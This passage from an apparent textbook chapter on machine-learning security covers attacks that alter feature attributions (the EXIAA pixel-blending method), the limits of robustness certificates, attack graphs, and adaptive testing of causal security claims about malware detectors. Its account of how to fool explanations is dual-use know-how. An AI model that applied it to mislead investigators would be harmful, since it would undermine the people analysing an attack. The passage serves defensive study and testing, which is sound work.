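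An attacker may also try to mislead the person investigating the attack. Feature attributions, such as the integrated gradients used to mask pixels, are vulnerable partly because they depend on choices that a reader rarely sees. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, identify five:

- what it means for a feature to be absent
- which reference input to compare with
- which path to follow from the reference to the input
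- which nearby inputs to test
- what quantity to divide among the features as it passes back through the network

Changing only the reference can reverse the ranking of features in an attribution. Suppose a lender's model adds income and savings, and an applicant has 3 units of income and 1 of savings. Compared with a reference applicant who has neither, income contributes 3 and savings 1. Compared with one who has 3 units of income and no savings, income contributes 0 and savings 1. Both attributions are correct, but each explains the difference from a different reference applicant. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

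They also say that most attributions, including all gradient-based ones, are associational and not causal. That claim is too strong if the question is only how the model's output responds to its input, because anyone can change an input and rerun the model. They themselves describe replacing a feature with its reference value as a hard intervention. But they are right that an attribution doesn't show what would happen in the world if someone changed the feature, since other features or the true label might also change.

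In *EXIAA*, Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025) change the explanation for a model's classification of an image while trying to keep the predicted class the same. For a photograph of a dog, they find the class with the second-highest predicted probability, say "cat", and choose the image that the model labels as a cat with the highest confidence. They then use an attribution method to find the pixels in the cat image that most support that label, and blend them faintly into the dog photograph. The attack takes one step and requires only the model's predictions and explanations. Across two networks and three attribution methods, it changed explanations much more than random noise of comparable strength did.

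An explanation can change and still be accurate. The altered photograph is a new input that contains traces of a cat, so an attribution that gives them weight may be correct. The blending strengths ranged from imperceptible to quite visible. The experiment shows that these explanations are unstable, so an investigator shouldn't treat one attribution map as evidence of what an attacker did. The investigator can test the map by restoring the highlighted pixels to their original values and running the model again. The result of that test is hard to fake, even for someone who can fake a map, although redundant changes could still make it misleading.

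Freiesleben warns that accurate explanations can reveal enough about a model to help someone attack it. Amich and Eshete's experiment with malware detectors supports this, because their attacks were more effective when they used explanations to choose which features to change.

### Certificates and attack graphs

A certificate of robustness is a proof that no permitted change to a given input alters the model's prediction. It sets an upper limit on an attack's effect, which a search for attacks can't do. For the linear model of CIFAR-10 images, no change of up to 8 levels per pixel value can move the output by more than 0.96, so an image whose score is 1 above the decision threshold is safe from every such attack, whatever the attacker knows.

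One method for deep networks passes ranges of possible values through the layers instead of single values. The resulting ranges can be too wide. If a lies between 0 and 1, then a − a is always 0, but a calculation that treats the two terms separately gives a range from −1 to 1. So an attack on an image may be impossible even when this method can't certify the image.

A certificate also doesn't show that the prediction is correct. A classifier that labels every image "dog" would receive a certificate for each one. A certificate for small pixel changes doesn't cover a sticker on a road sign or poisoned training data.

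Security teams use attack graphs to trace the routes an intruder could take through a system, such as from a stolen password to a shared folder, then to the training data and the model. If defenders block at least one step on every route in the graph, the attacker can't reach the target by any of them. An arrow in an attack graph means that one step makes another possible, whereas an arrow in a causal graph means that changing one variable can change another. Getting a file past a malware detector is also harder to represent as either possible or impossible, because success depends on the file and on what the attacker knows. NIST's *Modeling and Security Analysis of Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* argues that existing frameworks for analysing causality in security don't adequately handle the relationships that machine learning introduces, and proposes a new way to model them.

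| Method | What it can establish | What must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate | No permitted change alters this prediction | The attacker can make only permitted changes |
| Attack graph | No listed route reaches the target | The list of routes is complete |
| Causal explanation | What a particular change will do, and through which variables | The causal graph is correct |

A causal explanation alone doesn't guarantee that attacks will fail. It can help with the assumptions behind the other two, for example by identifying which features an attacker can change without changing the true label.

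### Testing a causal security claim

Suppose an analyst claims that attacks on a malware detector succeed because they add library A or library B, and that the detector will be secure once it ignores both. The analyst should first write down the causal graph, noting which variables the attacker can set and which arrows are missing, and state in advance what result would refute the claim. If another graph fits the existing data equally well, the analyst should look for an experiment that would distinguish them.

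The next step is to predict the results of interventions that were not used to build the explanation. These should include new programs and new kinds of change, just as a fair test of prompt features would hold out whole jailbreak templates. If 300 such trials produce no wrong predictions, the error rate for changes of that kind is probably below 1%. This calculation assumes that the trials are a random sample of the changes that matter, but an attacker has no reason to choose changes at random.

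The analyst can test whether the chosen features matter more than others by restoring the same number of randomly chosen features and comparing the results. CARE's designers similarly compared their selected neurons with random ones. For a claim about a network's internal mechanism, the analyst can also repeat the whole analysis on a copy with random weights. An explanation that fits this copy equally well can't describe something the network learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists several methods, including feature attribution and causal abstraction, that have produced plausible explanations of untrained networks. In the paper's own demonstration, a simple classifier used the activations of a language model with random weights to predict, with some success, whether film reviews were positive.

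The analyst should also restore or remove features in groups, because A and B are redundant causes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats this redundancy as a deeper problem than random error, because several incompatible explanations can each fit the same behaviour. Nobody can test every combination of features in a large network, so a claim about such a network should state which combinations the analyst tested.

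The final test is an adaptive attack by someone who has the explanation, including the graph and the list of important features. The attacker should try to get malware past the detector without using A or B, and to make the analyst's method blame harmless features. If malware that uses a third library gets past the detector, the explanation may still be right about the earlier attacks, but the claim that the detector is secure is false.
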